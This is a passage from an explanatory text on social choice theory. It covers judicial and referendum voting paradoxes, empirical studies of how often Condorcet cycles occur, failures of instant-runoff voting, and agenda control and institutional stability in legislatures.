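A group can also take the questions in a fixed order, following the majority each time unless earlier answers already settle the matter. If the court takes liability last, it finds the defendant liable. If it takes liability first and the obligation second, it finds that he is not liable but had an obligation, so it must conclude that he didn't do it, although two of the three judges think he did. The majority loses on whichever question comes last, so whoever sets the order can choose the result.

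Sometimes events determine the order in which a group decides linked questions. List and Pettit imagine a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. When it considers cuts to other spending in September, its earlier votes may already have committed it to an answer that most members reject.

Another solution is to let one person or a small body produce a complete and consistent set of answers, though this gives up anonymity. List and Pettit think many corporations implicitly give their directors this role, with the possibility of a shareholder revolt as a check. The group can also limit this power to cases where its own votes conflict.

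Two other methods would not settle the court example. Requiring more than two-thirds support for every proposition guarantees consistency here, because at least one judge must support any three propositions that pass, and each judge's own answers are consistent. But a three-judge court would then need unanimity and would reach no verdict. The court could instead choose the consistent set of answers that differs least, in total, from the three judges' answers. The judges' own positions tie under this method, because each differs from the other two on a total of four answers.

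An expert panel that doesn't need yes-or-no answers can average its members' probabilities, which always gives consistent results. But the averages can imply that two events are linked even when every member thinks they are independent. Suppose one expert gives each event a 90 percent chance and another gives each 10 percent. The first then puts the chance of both events happening at 81 percent and the second at 1 percent, for an average of 41 percent. The average chance of each event is 50 percent, so the chance of both would be only 25 percent if the events were independent.

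### What courts do

American judges mostly vote on the conclusion. The legal scholar John Rogers found that the "overwhelming practice" of Supreme Court justices was to vote for the outcome their own reasoning led to. David Post and Steven Salop had argued that judges should instead vote against their own view of a case if most of their colleagues reject an essential step in their reasoning. Under that rule, judges 2 and 3 in the example would both have to vote for liability.

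In *The One and the Many* (1993), Kornhauser and Sager argued that neither method is always better and that judges who notice the paradox should choose between them deliberately, by a separate vote if necessary. This makes the choice transparent, but the judges would already know which verdict each method would produce, so judges 2 and 3 could protect their preferred outcome by voting for the conclusion-based method.

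The problem occurs in practice. *Precedent-Based Voting Paradox* (2010) describes how a litigant can lose in the Supreme Court even though a majority of the justices agrees with the litigant on each issue. It suggests that this may explain the voting in *Bush v. Gore*, the case that ended the dispute over the 2000 presidential election. The paper identifies eleven instances from before 2010, which is few for a court more than two centuries old.

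Courts also limit the damage by not requiring judges to agree on reasons. Levmore's *Ruling Majorities and Reasoning Pluralities* observes that many appellate courts require a majority for the outcome but accept a plurality for the reasoning. In List and Pettit's terms, these courts give up completeness, and later courts have to work out what the case established.

Many appellate courts and regulatory commissions produce verdicts and reasons at the same time, so the two still affect each other. Parameswaran, Cameron and Kornhauser (2021) model this practice in *Bargaining and Strategic Voting on Appellate Courts*. In their model, the median judge's vote decides who wins, although that judge and others may not vote sincerely.

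### Referendums on several issues

Voters in a referendum don't have to give reasons, but their preferences on one question may depend on the answers to others. Economists call such preferences *nonseparable*. Suppose a town holds three simultaneous votes, on a pool, a library and a park. The voters form three equal blocs:

| Bloc | Favourite package | Pool | Library | Park |
|---|---|---|---|---|
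| 1 | Pool and library | Yes | Yes | No |
| 2 | Pool and park | Yes | No | Yes |
| 3 | Library and park | No | Yes | Yes |

Everyone thinks building all three projects would raise taxes so much that it is the worst of the eight possible packages. If people vote on each project according to their favourite package, each project passes by two to one and the town builds all three.

Lacy and Niou (2000), in *A Problem with Referendums*, show that deciding each issue by a separate majority vote can produce the package that every voter ranks last. They also report a milder failure of this method in a real online vote.

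Voters who foresee the result cannot easily prevent it. If only bloc 1 switches to opposing the library, the town builds just the pool and the park, which everyone prefers to building all three projects. But if each bloc drops a different project, every project gets only one bloc's support and the town builds nothing.

California's voters faced a similar choice in 2006, when Propositions 1A and 1B both offered more money for transport. Someone who wanted one of them but not both had to guess whether the other would pass. Both passed by large margins. *Combinatorial Voting* (Ahn and Oliveros, 2010) uses such cases to study strategic voting on linked measures. In one of its examples, nearly everyone wants two measures to pass together but would slightly rather see both fail than only one pass. A few voters want both to fail, and a few want only the first to pass.

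A vote on the first measure matters only if the other voters split evenly on it. In that case, half of them want neither measure, and together with those who want only the first, they would defeat the second. So a voter who wants both should vote against the first, to avoid passing it without the second. In the example's only reasonable equilibrium, both measures fail, although nearly everyone wants both. Real voters probably don't reason this carefully about such an unlikely tie, so the example is more useful as evidence that separate ballots can fail than as a forecast of how people will vote.

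Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour (1998), in *The paradox of multiple elections*, studied a related problem, in which the winning package gets the fewest votes of all possible packages. They examined about 1.8 million ballots from Los Angeles County in 1990, when Californians voted on 28 propositions, and found that nobody had voted for the combination that won in the county. But 28 yes-or-no questions have about 268 million possible combinations, so most were bound to get no votes.

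Three environmental bond measures on the same ballot provide stronger evidence. The county approved the first and third and rejected the second, a combination that fewer than 6 percent of voters chose. Twenty-six percent voted for all three, and 25 percent voted against all three. But the ballots don't record second choices, so many of these voters may have found the result an acceptable compromise. The ballots also don't show whether people's views on one bond depended on the others.

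Voting on whole packages would let people express such links, but $n$ yes-or-no questions produce $2^n$ packages. Three questions already mean ranking eight options, and nobody could rank the 268 million in California. Voters could name only their favourite package, but this has the same weaknesses as plurality voting, and supporting all three bonds would have won with 26 percent. There also isn't always a package that beats every other head to head, and Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer prove in *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* that finding out whether one exists is computationally hard in general.

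### Why parties and budgets bundle issues

Institutions usually keep the number of options small by having someone put together a few packages. Parties offer voters a handful of platforms, and governments present budgets whose parts must fit a total. A budget that could pay for only two projects would have ruled out the town's worst package before anyone voted.

Legislatures can also handle linked issues by voting on them one after another or by trading votes. Lacy and Niou show that either method prevents the worst results. For example, if the town first approves the pool and the library, everyone will then vote against the park. In *A problem with referendums*, they conclude that both methods are easier to use in legislatures than in referendums. Stearns (2012), in *Direct (Anti-)Democracy*, likewise rejects the common assumption that the voting mechanism itself makes referendums more democratic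 than legislation.

Bundling issues can change the winner even when each voter's opinion on one issue doesn't depend on the others. Suppose five voters weigh three issues equally, and one party promises yes on all three while the other promises no.

| Voter | Issue 1 | Issue 2 | Issue 3 | Party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | No | No party |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No party |
| 3 | No | No | Yes | No party |
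| 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes party |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes party |

Yes has a three-to-two majority on every issue, but the No party wins the election three to two because three voters agree with it on two of the three issues. Political scientists call this *Ostrogorski's paradox*. The election result isn't obviously wrong, since deciding issue by issue would leave three of the five voters on the losing side on most issues.

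It does give politicians a reason to care about which issues are packaged together. Lacy and Niou, in *Nonseparable Preferences and Issue Packaging in Elections*, consider a candidate who is stuck with an unpopular position, perhaps because of the party's reputation. If that is the only issue, the candidate will lose. With more issues, the candidate might still win, as the No party in the table does despite being on the unpopular side of all three.

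Whoever puts a package together also gains power over its contents. Suppose the town council holds a single vote on whether to build both the pool and the library or nothing, and each bloc would rather have one of its two projects than none. The proposal passes unanimously, but either of the other pairs would too, so the council decides which bloc gets its favourite when it chooses the pair.

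## How often voting paradoxes occur in real elections

Most of the cycles and reversals described so far come from invented profiles, which show that these paradoxes can occur but not how often they do. Researchers have calculated their frequency for imaginary voters and counted cases in surveys and ballots, with very different results.

### Voters who rank at random

The simplest calculation assumes that every voter picks a ranking at random, with all rankings equally likely. With three voters and three options, this random-voter model gives the 12 cycles in 216 profiles mentioned earlier, or 5.6 percent. For large electorates, the figure rises to about 9 percent.

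To see why, consider option A's margins over B and over C. With many voters, both behave like normally distributed quantities centred on zero. They are correlated, because a voter who ranks A first adds to both margins and a voter who ranks A last subtracts from both. Four of the six possible rankings put A first or last and two put it in the middle, so the correlation is $(4-2)/6=1/3$. The chance that A beats both rivals is then

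$$\frac14+\frac{1}{2\pi}\arcsin\frac13\approx 0.304.$$

With three candidates, a Condorcet winner exists in about 91.2 percent of cases, and the other 8.8 percent are cycles. *Condorcet Winner Probabilities* derives the limiting probability for any number of candidates. Such calculations usually assume an odd number of voters, as *An Analysis of Random Elections with Large Numbers of Voters* (2020) does, so that no head-to-head vote can end in a tie.

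The psychologist Michel Regenwetter and his colleagues objected that this model comes close to maximising cycles. If all rankings are equally likely, the population is evenly split on every pair of options, and chance decides each head-to-head vote. Real populations lean one way or the other. If 51 percent of a population prefers A to B, a random sample of 100,000 voters will almost certainly contain a majority for A. A large electorate will therefore almost always reproduce the population's leanings, and the chance of a cycle falls towards zero as the electorate grows, unless those leanings already form a cycle.

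### Why a line of options prevents cycles

Black's result that single-peaked preferences rule out majority cycles has a short proof. Suppose majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Any two majorities share at least one voter, so somebody prefers both A to B and B to C, and therefore ranks C last. By the same argument, somebody ranks A last and somebody ranks B last. But if the options lie on a line and each voter likes them less the further they are from that voter's favourite in either direction, nobody ranks the middle one of the three last, so the cycle cannot arise.

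If an odd number of voters are ordered along the line by their favourites, the middle voter's favourite is the Condorcet winner. Call this option M. The voters whose favourite is M or lies to its left form a majority, and they all prefer M to any option on its right. By the same reasoning, a majority prefers M to any option on its left.

Plurality and instant-runoff voting both failed to elect this winner in the 100-voter election, even though preferences there were single-peaked, with C in the middle. So the choice of voting rule would matter even if cycles never occurred.

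Large electorates almost never satisfy the condition exactly, because a single voter who ranks L, R, C breaks it. A weaker, more realistic condition is that people rank the middle option last less often than the options on either side. In a survey from the 2017 Dutch election, for example, fewer than 20 percent of respondents ranked the centrist party D66 last among three leading parties. This pattern makes cycles less likely but doesn't rule them out.

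### Surveys of national elections

Van Deemen (2014) reviewed the evidence in *On the empirical relevance of Condorcet's paradox* and concluded that it was still unclear whether cycles matter in practice. The evidence was too thin to settle the question. Ordinary ballots record only a first choice, so they cannot reveal a cycle.

Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, avoided this problem by using surveys in which voters rate up to nine parties or candidates on an 11-point scale. They turned the ratings into rankings for 253 elections in 59 countries (212 parliamentary and 41 presidential), with an average of about 1,730 respondents per election. They then used the rankings to compare the parties or candidates in pairs.

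Barbaro and Kurella found no cycle at the top in any parliamentary election and one in the presidential elections, in Peru in 2011. To allow for sampling error, they drew 10,000 new samples, with replacement, from each election's respondents. In 198 of the parliamentary elections and 34 of the presidential ones, none of these samples produced a cycle. In Peru's presidential election, about 26 percent did. When they reweighted the respondents to correct for under-represented groups of voters, the Peruvian cycle disappeared from all 10,000 samples, and Alejandro Toledo was the Condorcet winner in 96.7 percent of them. In Croatia's 2007 election, however, cycles appeared in 11.4 percent of the reweighted samples.

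A close race alone does not create a cycle. In the 2013 German survey, 799 respondents preferred the Christian Democrats to the Social Democrats, and 772 preferred the Social Democrats. The Social Democrats came out ahead in about a quarter of the new samples, but the Greens stayed too far behind both parties to complete a cycle.

Ideology seems to be the main reason for these results. Respondents gave lower ratings to parties further from them on the left–right scale, and this distance accounted for about half the variation in ratings. A single scale is still a simplification, because in 83 percent of the elections, describing the ratings well required two or three underlying dimensions.

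In *The Core of the Party System*, Kalandrakis and Desai (2025) report a Condorcet winner among the parties in only 13.8 percent of election surveys, and in 42.3 percent at most, which seems to contradict the findings above. But they also looked for *core parties*, which may tie with other parties but lose to none head to head. According to Barbaro and Kurella, they found a core party in every election. If a party is unbeaten, the lack of a Condorcet winner must be due to a tie rather than a cycle among the leading parties.

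The disagreement is probably about how clear a lead has to be to count as a win. In an earlier version of their paper, Desai and Kalandrakis (2022) ran statistical tests on 1,176 parties in 196 surveys. In nearly half the tests, they could not rule out that the party was a core party, and in only about 7 percent, they could not rule out that it was a Condorcet winner. Barbaro and Kurella's main count treats any lead among respondents as a win, including the German lead of 27.

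### Condorcet winners who lose

Even when there is a Condorcet winner, it can lose the election. Barbaro and Kurella found that the Condorcet winner was the largest party in only 61 percent of parliamentary elections under proportional representation. In the Netherlands in 2017, for example, the Condorcet winner was D66, which came fourth with 12 percent of the vote. Coalitions make this matter much less, since the Condorcet winner joined the government about nine times in ten.

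A presidential election has no such remedy. The survey ratings for Mexico's 2000 election imply that the winner, Vicente Fox, was a *Condorcet loser*, a candidate who would lose to each of the others head to head. They also imply that Cuauhtémoc Cárdenas, who came third, would have beaten every rival head to head.

Capozza, Durante and George, in *Majority Lost*, estimate that the Condorcet winner failed to win in 20 to 30 percent of multiparty elections since 1940, and that the Condorcet loser won in roughly 10 percent. They linked constituency results in 96 countries to measures of party ideology, and found most of the failures under plurality rule. Ordinary ballots don't record second choices, so they had to infer these from party positions, and the exact percentages deserve some caution. Even so, failing to elect a Condorcet winner appears to be far more common than not having one.

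### Ranked ballots

Where people vote by ranking candidates, researchers can check the ballots directly for cycles. In *BallotRank*, Todd and Volić (2026) did this for nearly 2,000 elections and a large set of internet polls.

| Source | Number | Average candidates | Average voters | Share with a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 538 | 5 | 70,794 | 99.63% |
| Scottish councils | 1,070 | 7 | 5,125 | 98.69% |
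| Australia | 328 | 6 | 48,475 | 100% |
| Internet polls | 22,309 | 9 | 33 | 73.62% |

(The averages for the internet polls cover only those with a Condorcet winner, and the American figures include 28 elections for officers of the American Psychological Association.)

The two American exceptions were close. In a 2021 Minneapolis council election, Arab beat Gordon by 225 votes, Gordon beat Worlobah by 73, and Worlobah beat Arab by 15. If eight voters who ranked Worlobah above Arab had reversed the two, Arab would have been the Condorcet winner. In a 2022 Oakland school board election, the three margins were 557, 299 and 46.

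*An Empirical Analysis of the Effect of Ballot Truncation on Ranked-Choice Electoral Outcomes* (2023) found no Condorcet winner in 13 of 1,171 elections, a similar rate. It also tested whether limiting how many candidates voters may rank changes the instant-runoff winner. Simulations had suggested that different limits would produce different winners in more than half of six-candidate elections, but the winner did not change that often with real ballots.

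The internet polls lack a Condorcet winner much more often, but that doesn't always mean there is a cycle. A Condorcet winner has to beat every rival outright, so a tie for the top also prevents one. If only two people vote, for instance, there is a Condorcet winner only when they have the same favourite.

Todd and Volić don't count ties separately, but small electorates seem to explain much of the gap. Electowiki's *Condorcet winner criterion* reports that Andrew Myers, who runs the polling service, found a Condorcet winner in 83 percent of nonpolitical polls with at least 10 votes and in 98.8 percent of those with at least 300. Ties are more common in small groups, but so are accidental cycles, which occur when a small set of voters happens to differ from the population it comes from. It is therefore hard to say how much of the gap is due to ties alone.

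### Rankings by criteria

Cycles are more common when the "voters" are not people. In *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections*, Boehmer and Schaar (2023) assembled 7,582 sets of rankings, mostly from sports, music charts and published indicators. In their Formula 1 data, the drivers are the candidates and each lap counts as one voter, with drivers ranked by lap time. In their city rankings, the voters are twelve quality-of-life indicators. To compare these sources, they drew 500 smaller elections from each, with 15 candidates and 30 voters.

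A Condorcet winner existed in 86 percent of these elections overall, but in only 37 percent of the city rankings. Ties explain some of the difference. In another 8 percent overall, and 28 percent of the city rankings, at least one option was unbeaten but tied with another. In the remaining 6 percent overall, and 35 percent of the city rankings, every option lost to some other option, which can happen only if there is a cycle.

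The city rankings resemble the case of Nurmi's official, whose three criteria for judging universities produced a cycle. Voters often share a rough sense of left and right, but there is no reason to expect a dozen indicators to arrange cities along one dimension. The low rates in political elections are therefore a poor guide to decisions that combine many criteria.

Boehmer and Schaar also found that voting rules agree much less when there is no Condorcet winner. Plurality and the Borda count chose the same winner in 74 percent of all the elections they studied. In elections without a Condorcet winner, agreement between most pairs of rules was 27 to 48 percentage points lower. Single-peaked preferences guarantee a Condorcet winner, but only 1.3 percent of the elections had them, so even in this collection most Condorcet winners existed without that guarantee.

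### Other failures of instant-runoff voting

Instant-runoff voting can go wrong in several ways that don't require a cycle. In *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022*, Graham-Squire and McCune (2023) looked for these failures in 182 elections where no candidate had a majority of first choices.

| Failure | Meaning | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Upward monotonicity | The winner would have lost if some voters had ranked the winner higher | 1.6% |
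| Downward monotonicity | A loser would have won if some voters had ranked that candidate lower | 1.1% |
| No-show | Some voters would have got a result they preferred by not voting | 0.5% |
| Condorcet failure | A Condorcet winner existed but lost | 1.1% |
| Spoiler effect | The winner would have changed if one or more losers had withdrawn | 1.6% |

The 100-voter election has a no-show failure. When everyone votes, C drops out first and R wins. If 16 of L's 40 supporters stay home, L has only 24 votes and drops out instead. L's remaining ballots go to C, who beats R by 49 to 35. The 16 absentees prefer C to R, so they do better by not voting.

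The Minneapolis election with the cycle also shows how extra support can make a candidate lose. Gordon was eliminated before the final round, in which Worlobah narrowly beat Arab. If 456 voters who ranked Arab first and Worlobah second had ranked Worlobah first instead, Arab would have been eliminated before Gordon. Worlobah would then have faced Gordon in the final round and lost by 73 votes.

A San Francisco election in 2020 shows the reverse, where a losing candidate would have won if some supporters had ranked him lower. With three candidates left, Engardio had 14,119 votes, Melgar 11,652 and Nguyen 10,855. Nguyen was eliminated and Melgar won. If 800 of the voters who ranked Engardio first and Nguyen second had swapped them, Melgar would have been eliminated and Engardio would have beaten Nguyen by 17,369 to 17,363. With 797 swaps, Nguyen would only have tied Melgar for second place,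 and with 803, Nguyen would have tied Engardio in the final. Nobody could plan a manoeuvre this precise, but people may still object to a rule that makes it possible.

The same few elections account for most of these failures, including Burlington in 2009 and Alaska in August 2022. The rates would be lower if the sample included elections that someone won outright on first choices, since these failures cannot occur in them. But the researchers' software might have missed some monotonicity and no-show failures. In earlier work on 1,079 Scottish elections, most of which fill several seats, the same researchers found 21 upward monotonicity failures, or about 2 percent.

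In 95 of the 182 American elections, the winner had less than half of all the votes cast, because many ballots ranked neither finalist and did not count in the final round. This happened in 57 of the 72 elections in which officials did not let voters rank enough candidates to complete their ballots, and in 38 of the other 110. The lowest winning share was 24.3 percent, in a race for San Francisco supervisor.

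How often a paradox occurs can also depend on how it is defined. In *Instant Runoff Voting and the Reinforcement Paradox*, McCune and Wilson (2025) study cases in which a candidate wins each of two groups of ballots but loses when officials combine them. They conclude that three-candidate instant-runoff elections are highly susceptible to this, but they count an election if any division of its ballots has this effect, however artificial. In a 2022 Alaska state senate race, for example, the losing candidate Roger Holland wins both parts if one contains 1,614 carefully chosen ballots and the other contains the remaining 15,095, though he leads the smaller part by only two votes. Because the paradox is possible, officials still can't work out the overall winner from the winners at each polling station, and have to collect the full rankings first.

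Instant-runoff voting never elects a Condorcet loser unless there are ties, because such a candidate would lose the final round. It can elect the candidate who is weakest by another measure, such as Borda score. McCune and Wilson (2026), in *Can Ranked-Choice Voting Elect the Least Popular Candidate?*, estimate the chance of this at 5 percent or less in most of their models of three-candidate elections, but higher when voters are extremely polarised.

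### Whether discussion helps

List, Luskin and colleagues (2012) tested Miller's suggestion that discussion can make preferences single-peaked. Their paper, *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, used data from Deliberative Polls, in which a sample of citizens answers a questionnaire, discusses the issue and then answers again. Participants' preferences were closer to single-peaked after the discussion.

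According to the version published in 2013, the effect was larger on issues that had received less public attention and among people who seemed to have deliberated more effectively. List and colleagues report that greater agreement on the best option does not fully explain the change. People can accept that a dispute is about, say, how much to spend on public transport and still want very different amounts.

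Critics reply that it is hard to get people to agree on what a dispute is about. Some residents may see a new airport mainly as a question of jobs and others as one of noise, and discussion may not persuade either group to adopt the other's view. The finding is therefore most encouraging for unfamiliar questions on which people have not yet taken sides. In national elections, where parties have already organised opinion, cycles are so rare that discussion can do little to reduce them further.

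### What the data leave out

Parties narrow the options before voters rate or rank them. They choose nominees, combine many issues into one platform and compete along familiar ideological lines. The surveys therefore show that cycles are rare among the options voters are offered, but not that they are rare among all the policies a country might adopt. This narrowing, rather than voters' preferences, may be part of the reason the surveys find so few cycles.

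Survey ratings are also an imperfect substitute for ballots. Barbaro and Kurella assumed that respondents liked unrated parties less than rated ones, although giving unrated parties the median rating instead made little difference to the number of cycles. They treated each country as a single district, and they had to leave out some American presidential elections because the surveys covered only two candidates. Ranked ballots avoid some of these problems, but few places use them, and many ballots are incomplete.

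Elections between candidates are a poor guide to votes on how to divide money. If three people split a sum by majority vote, then whatever division is proposed, two of them can both get more by backing another that gives the third less, so no division is a Condorcet winner.

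## Agendas, committees and vetoes

Suppose three people have to divide 100 units of money by majority vote, and someone proposes (50, 50, 0), which gives half to each of the first two. The third person can then propose (60, 0, 40), which passes because the first and third both get more. The second person can respond with (0, 45, 55), which passes because the second and third both get more. But the first two both prefer the original proposal to this one, so (50, 50, 0) wins the next vote and the group is back where it started.

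Dividing money is an extreme case, because whatever one person gains somebody else loses. People deciding how much to spend on parks and roads usually have more in common, but in theory majority voting still generally fails to settle on a compromise when the options differ in more than one respect.

### Majority rule with two issues

The standard model treats each package of policies as a point on a map, with one axis for each issue. Every voter has a favourite point and prefers packages that lie closer to it. With a single issue the map is a line, and the median voter's favourite point beats every other in a majority vote, but with two issues such a point rarely exists.

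The economist Charles Plott showed in 1967 how special the exceptions are, and McKelvey, Ordeshook and Ungar (1980), in *Conditions for Voting Equilibria in Continuous Voter Distributions*, extended his result to a continuous spread of voters. At any package $x^*$, each voter has a direction in which they would most like to move. Let $C$ be a cone of directions starting from $x^*$, let $-C$ be the opposite cone, and let $\mu(C)$ be the share of voters whose preferred direction lies in $C$. Then $x^*$ is a majority equilibrium, meaning that no other package beats it, exactly when

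$$\mu(C)=\mu(-C)\quad\text{for every cone } C.$$

In other words, the voters pulling in any direction must exactly balance those pulling the opposite way.

Five voters whose favourites are arranged like the five spots on a die meet the condition for a small group. Four favourites are at the corners, (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the fifth is at the centre, (0, 0). Any voter who wants to move away from the centre is opposed by the voter directly across from them, and the fifth voter opposes every move, so the centre always wins. But if the favourite at (1, 1) shifts to (2, 1), it is no longer directly across from the one at (−1, −1), and the package (0.1, −0.15) beats the centre by three votes to two.

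Once the balance fails, a series of majority votes can move a group far from the centre. Suppose a council has three members whose favourite budgets for parks and roads, in millions, are (12, 12) for Ana, (18, 14) for Ben and (14, 19) for Cleo. The council starts at (14, 14) and votes on three proposals in turn. The table shows how far each budget is from each member's favourite.

| Package | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Who prefers it to the package above |
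|---|---|---|---|---|
| (14, 14) | 2.8 | 4.0 | 5.0 | |
| (18, 17) | 7.8 | 3.0 | 4.5 | Ben and Cleo |
| (10, 19) | 7.3 | 9.4 | 4.0 | Ana and Cleo |
| (15, 6) | 6.7 | 8.5 | 13.0 | Ana and Ben |

A majority supports every step, yet all three council members like the final budget less than the one they started with.

The political scientist Richard McKelvey showed in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (1979) that, with several issues, a chain of majority votes can generally lead from almost any package to almost any other. His assumptions were weak, chiefly that preferences change smoothly from one package to the next and that no two voters have the same preferences throughout any region of possible packages, however small. So someone who chooses the proposals can usually lead the group to virtually any package, including one that everybody dislikes.

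### Possible paths and likely ones

McKelvey proved that such paths exist, but he did not predict that any group will follow one. To lead the council to (15, 6), one person has to control every proposal and know all three members' favourites. The members have to vote each time for whichever package is nearer to their own favourite, without considering what will come next. Dowding (2006), in *Can Populism Be Defended?*, cites the theorists David Austen-Smith and Jeffrey Banks, who stressed that these theorems describe aggregation rules, not how individuals behave.

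The paths may also be too long to use. Grofman (1993), in *Public Choice, Civic Republicanism, and American Politics*, observes that even the fastest route away from the centre is a spiral, and that getting far along it takes more votes than any reasonable group would hold. Anyone who notices the drift can also propose a central package again, and in the council (14, 14) would beat (15, 6) unanimously.

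How many votes it takes depends on how the voters are spread out. Feld, Grofman and Miller, in *Limits on Agenda Control*, use the *yolk*, the smallest circle that touches or crosses every line dividing the voters in half. A winning proposal can be farther from the yolk's centre than the package it defeats, but by no more than the yolk's diameter. The council has just three members with very different favourites, so its yolk is almost 4 units across and three votes are enough to reach a very bad outcome. Large electorates with many voters near the middle usually have a much smaller yolk.

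### The order of votes

Controlling the order of votes is a more modest power than leading a group anywhere on the map, and it requires only three options. Grofman imagines a university department that has to answer yes or no to a controversial proposal, or leave the decision to the dean. It has three groups, none of them a majority:

- the first prefers yes, then the dean, then no
- the second prefers the dean, then no, then yes
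- the third prefers no, then yes, then the dean

Yes beats the dean, the dean beats no, and no beats yes, so this is a majority cycle. Suppose the chair puts two options to a vote and then puts the winner against the third.

| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | No | No or dean | Dean |
| Yes or dean | Yes | Yes or no | No |
| No or dean | Dean | Dean or yes | Yes |

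Whichever option the chair holds back until the final vote wins. Unless the department also votes between the winner and the option eliminated first, its members may never notice that the eliminated option would have beaten the winner.

Voters can defeat the plan if they anticipate it. Under the first order, the third group ends up with the dean, its last choice. If it votes yes in the first round instead of no, yes wins that round and then beats the dean, which gives the group its second choice.

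In the best-known real case, a university flying club was choosing which planes to get. Two members, Plott and the lawyer Michael Levine, designed the sequence of votes so that the club chose the planes the two of them wanted. They reproduced the result in an experiment, using cash payments to give participants preferences like those of the club's members.

Grofman doubts that this kind of agenda control would work in many other places. The club's agenda removed several options at a time, whereas most legislatures remove one. The agenda seems to have kept a Condorcet winner from winning, and Grofman thinks almost any other sequence would have spoiled the plan. The designers also needed nearly perfect information about what the other members wanted, and they needed the other members to lack the same information.

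### Why policies last

The economist Gordon Tullock pointed out that policies tend to stay in place for years and change gradually. He asked why, since governments should change course constantly if majorities can overturn almost any policy.

Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast answered that legislatures don't vote the way McKelvey's model assumes. They have committees that can propose changes only on their own subject, rules that exclude unrelated amendments, and several bodies that must agree before anything changes. Such rules can make an outcome stable even though a majority prefers something else. Shepsle called this a *structure-induced equilibrium*, in contrast to one that arises from preferences alone.

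In the council, (15, 15) beats (14, 14) because Ben and Cleo prefer it. Then (15, 14) beats (15, 15) because Ana and Ben prefer it, and (14, 14) beats (15, 14) because Ana and Cleo prefer it. Under simple majority rule, the council could repeat this cycle indefinitely.

Now suppose one committee handles parks and another handles roads, and nobody may amend a parks bill to change the roads budget. The members' favourite amounts are 12, 14 and 18 for parks, and 12, 14 and 19 for roads. The median is 14 for both, so no change from 14 can win a majority on either issue, and the budget (14, 14) is stable. Ben and Cleo still prefer (15, 15), but the rule stops them from changing both amounts at once, and each change fails on its own. From any other starting point, separate votes on the two issues lead to (14, 14).

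This works well because the amount each member wants for parks doesn't depend on what the council spends on roads. When people's views on one issue depend on what is decided on another, as in the referendum on the pool, library and park, separate votes can be stable and still produce a bad package.

Committees gain more power if they can refuse to act. Suppose parks spending stands at 16 and Ben controls the parks committee. If he sends the full council a bill, the others will amend it to 14, which is farther from the 18 he wants. So he sends nothing, and spending stays at 16 even though two of the three council members would cut it.

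A *closed rule*, which forbids amendments, gives a committee a different advantage. Say that Ben's committee writes the whole budget and the council can only accept it or keep the current one. If the current budget is (14, 14), Ben can't get his favourite, (18, 14), because both colleagues prefer the current budget. But he can get (17, 16), which Cleo also prefers to the current budget. If the current budget is (10, 19), Ben can get (18, 14), because Ana prefers it to the current budget. Grofman emphasises this limit on committees in the US House of Representatives, where a majority must still prefer a bill under a closed rule to no bill.

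Vetoes also keep policies in place. If every change to the budget needs the consent of both Ana and Ben, no package on the straight line between their favourites can be changed, since any move away from it makes at least one of them worse off. The council would keep the package (15, 13), for example, however much Cleo objected. Because the same is true of every package on the line, the result depends largely on where the budget started. A system with two legislative chambers and a presidential veto works similarly, so the stability of its policies doesn't show that most people like them.

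Informal norms may be part of the explanation, along with formal rules. Grofman and Scott Feld point to the norm of giving the status quo the benefit of the doubt, because people know what it is like and can't be sure what a change will bring. If each of the three council members supported a change only when it came at least 1.5 units closer to their favourite, nothing could beat (14, 14). In larger groups with more voters near the centre, even a slight bias toward the status quo can have the same effect.

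Parties also help by reducing many issues to a single left–right dimension. According to Grofman, this dimension accounts for about 85 percent of voting patterns in the US Congress. Members who call themselves liberal or conservative have reason to vote with others who use the same label, even on issues such as strip mining that their own voters hardly think about.

Experiments suggest that results would often be moderate even without committees. *The Reception of Social Choice Theory by Democratic Theory* (Mackie 2009) reviews studies in which researchers gave each participant a favourite point on a map and paid them more the closer the majority's choice came to it. The choices fell around the centre. William Bianco and colleagues found in 2006 that 93 percent of them were in the *uncovered set*, which contains the packages that can defeat any other directly or through one intermediate package.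 This set was quite large in some experiments, so the figure is weaker evidence than it sounds. But within the set, choices also tended to lie towards the middle, and nobody has fully explained why.

Dividing money remains the hard case because the uncovered set then includes almost every possible division. Even so, Mackie reports that some legislatures settle such disputes by giving everyone a share, perhaps because members care about fairness.

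### Fights over the rules

William Riker thought Shepsle's answer only moved the problem to the choice of rules. Riker (1980) argued in *Implications from the Disequilibrium of Majority Rule for the Study of Institutions* that people who lose under a set of institutions will try to change them. If rules decide which policies win, anyone with foresight will judge the rules by the policies they produce, so disagreement about policy becomes disagreement about rules. Riker therefore called institutions "congealed tastes" and "unstable constants", which last longer than particular decisions but not forever.

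On the council, Ben and Cleo would both gain from abolishing the rule against unrelated amendments, because they could then pass (15, 15). Together they are a majority, so they could abolish it if a simple majority can change the rules.

They may still hesitate, because once the rule is gone, Ana can offer Ben (15, 14), which leaves Cleo slightly worse off than she was at the start. A member who can't predict where open-ended voting will lead has some reason to keep a rule that guarantees a tolerable result. Many constitutions also require more than a simple majority for amendments, but then we need to explain why people continue to obey that requirement.

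Part of the answer may be that rules are useful only if others follow them too, and a faction that abandons the constitution can't count on everyone else accepting its replacement. Ordeshook (1992), in *Constitutional Stability*, defends Riker's emphasis on devices such as two chambers, vetoes and scheduled elections, and adds federalism to the list. He counts the American Civil War as a success for the constitution, which is hard to reconcile with the ordinary meaning of stability.

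The political scientist Nicholas Miller proposed in 1983 that unstable majorities could protect institutions, because people who lose today have less reason to attack the system if a different majority may form tomorrow. Mackie replies that if majority rule lets extreme minorities win, most people will often get policies they oppose, which is unlikely to make them loyal, but that if results stay near the centre, extreme minorities have little hope of winning. In the five-voter group arranged like the spots on a die, the middle voter can join six different three-person majorities, and all six choose the same policy.

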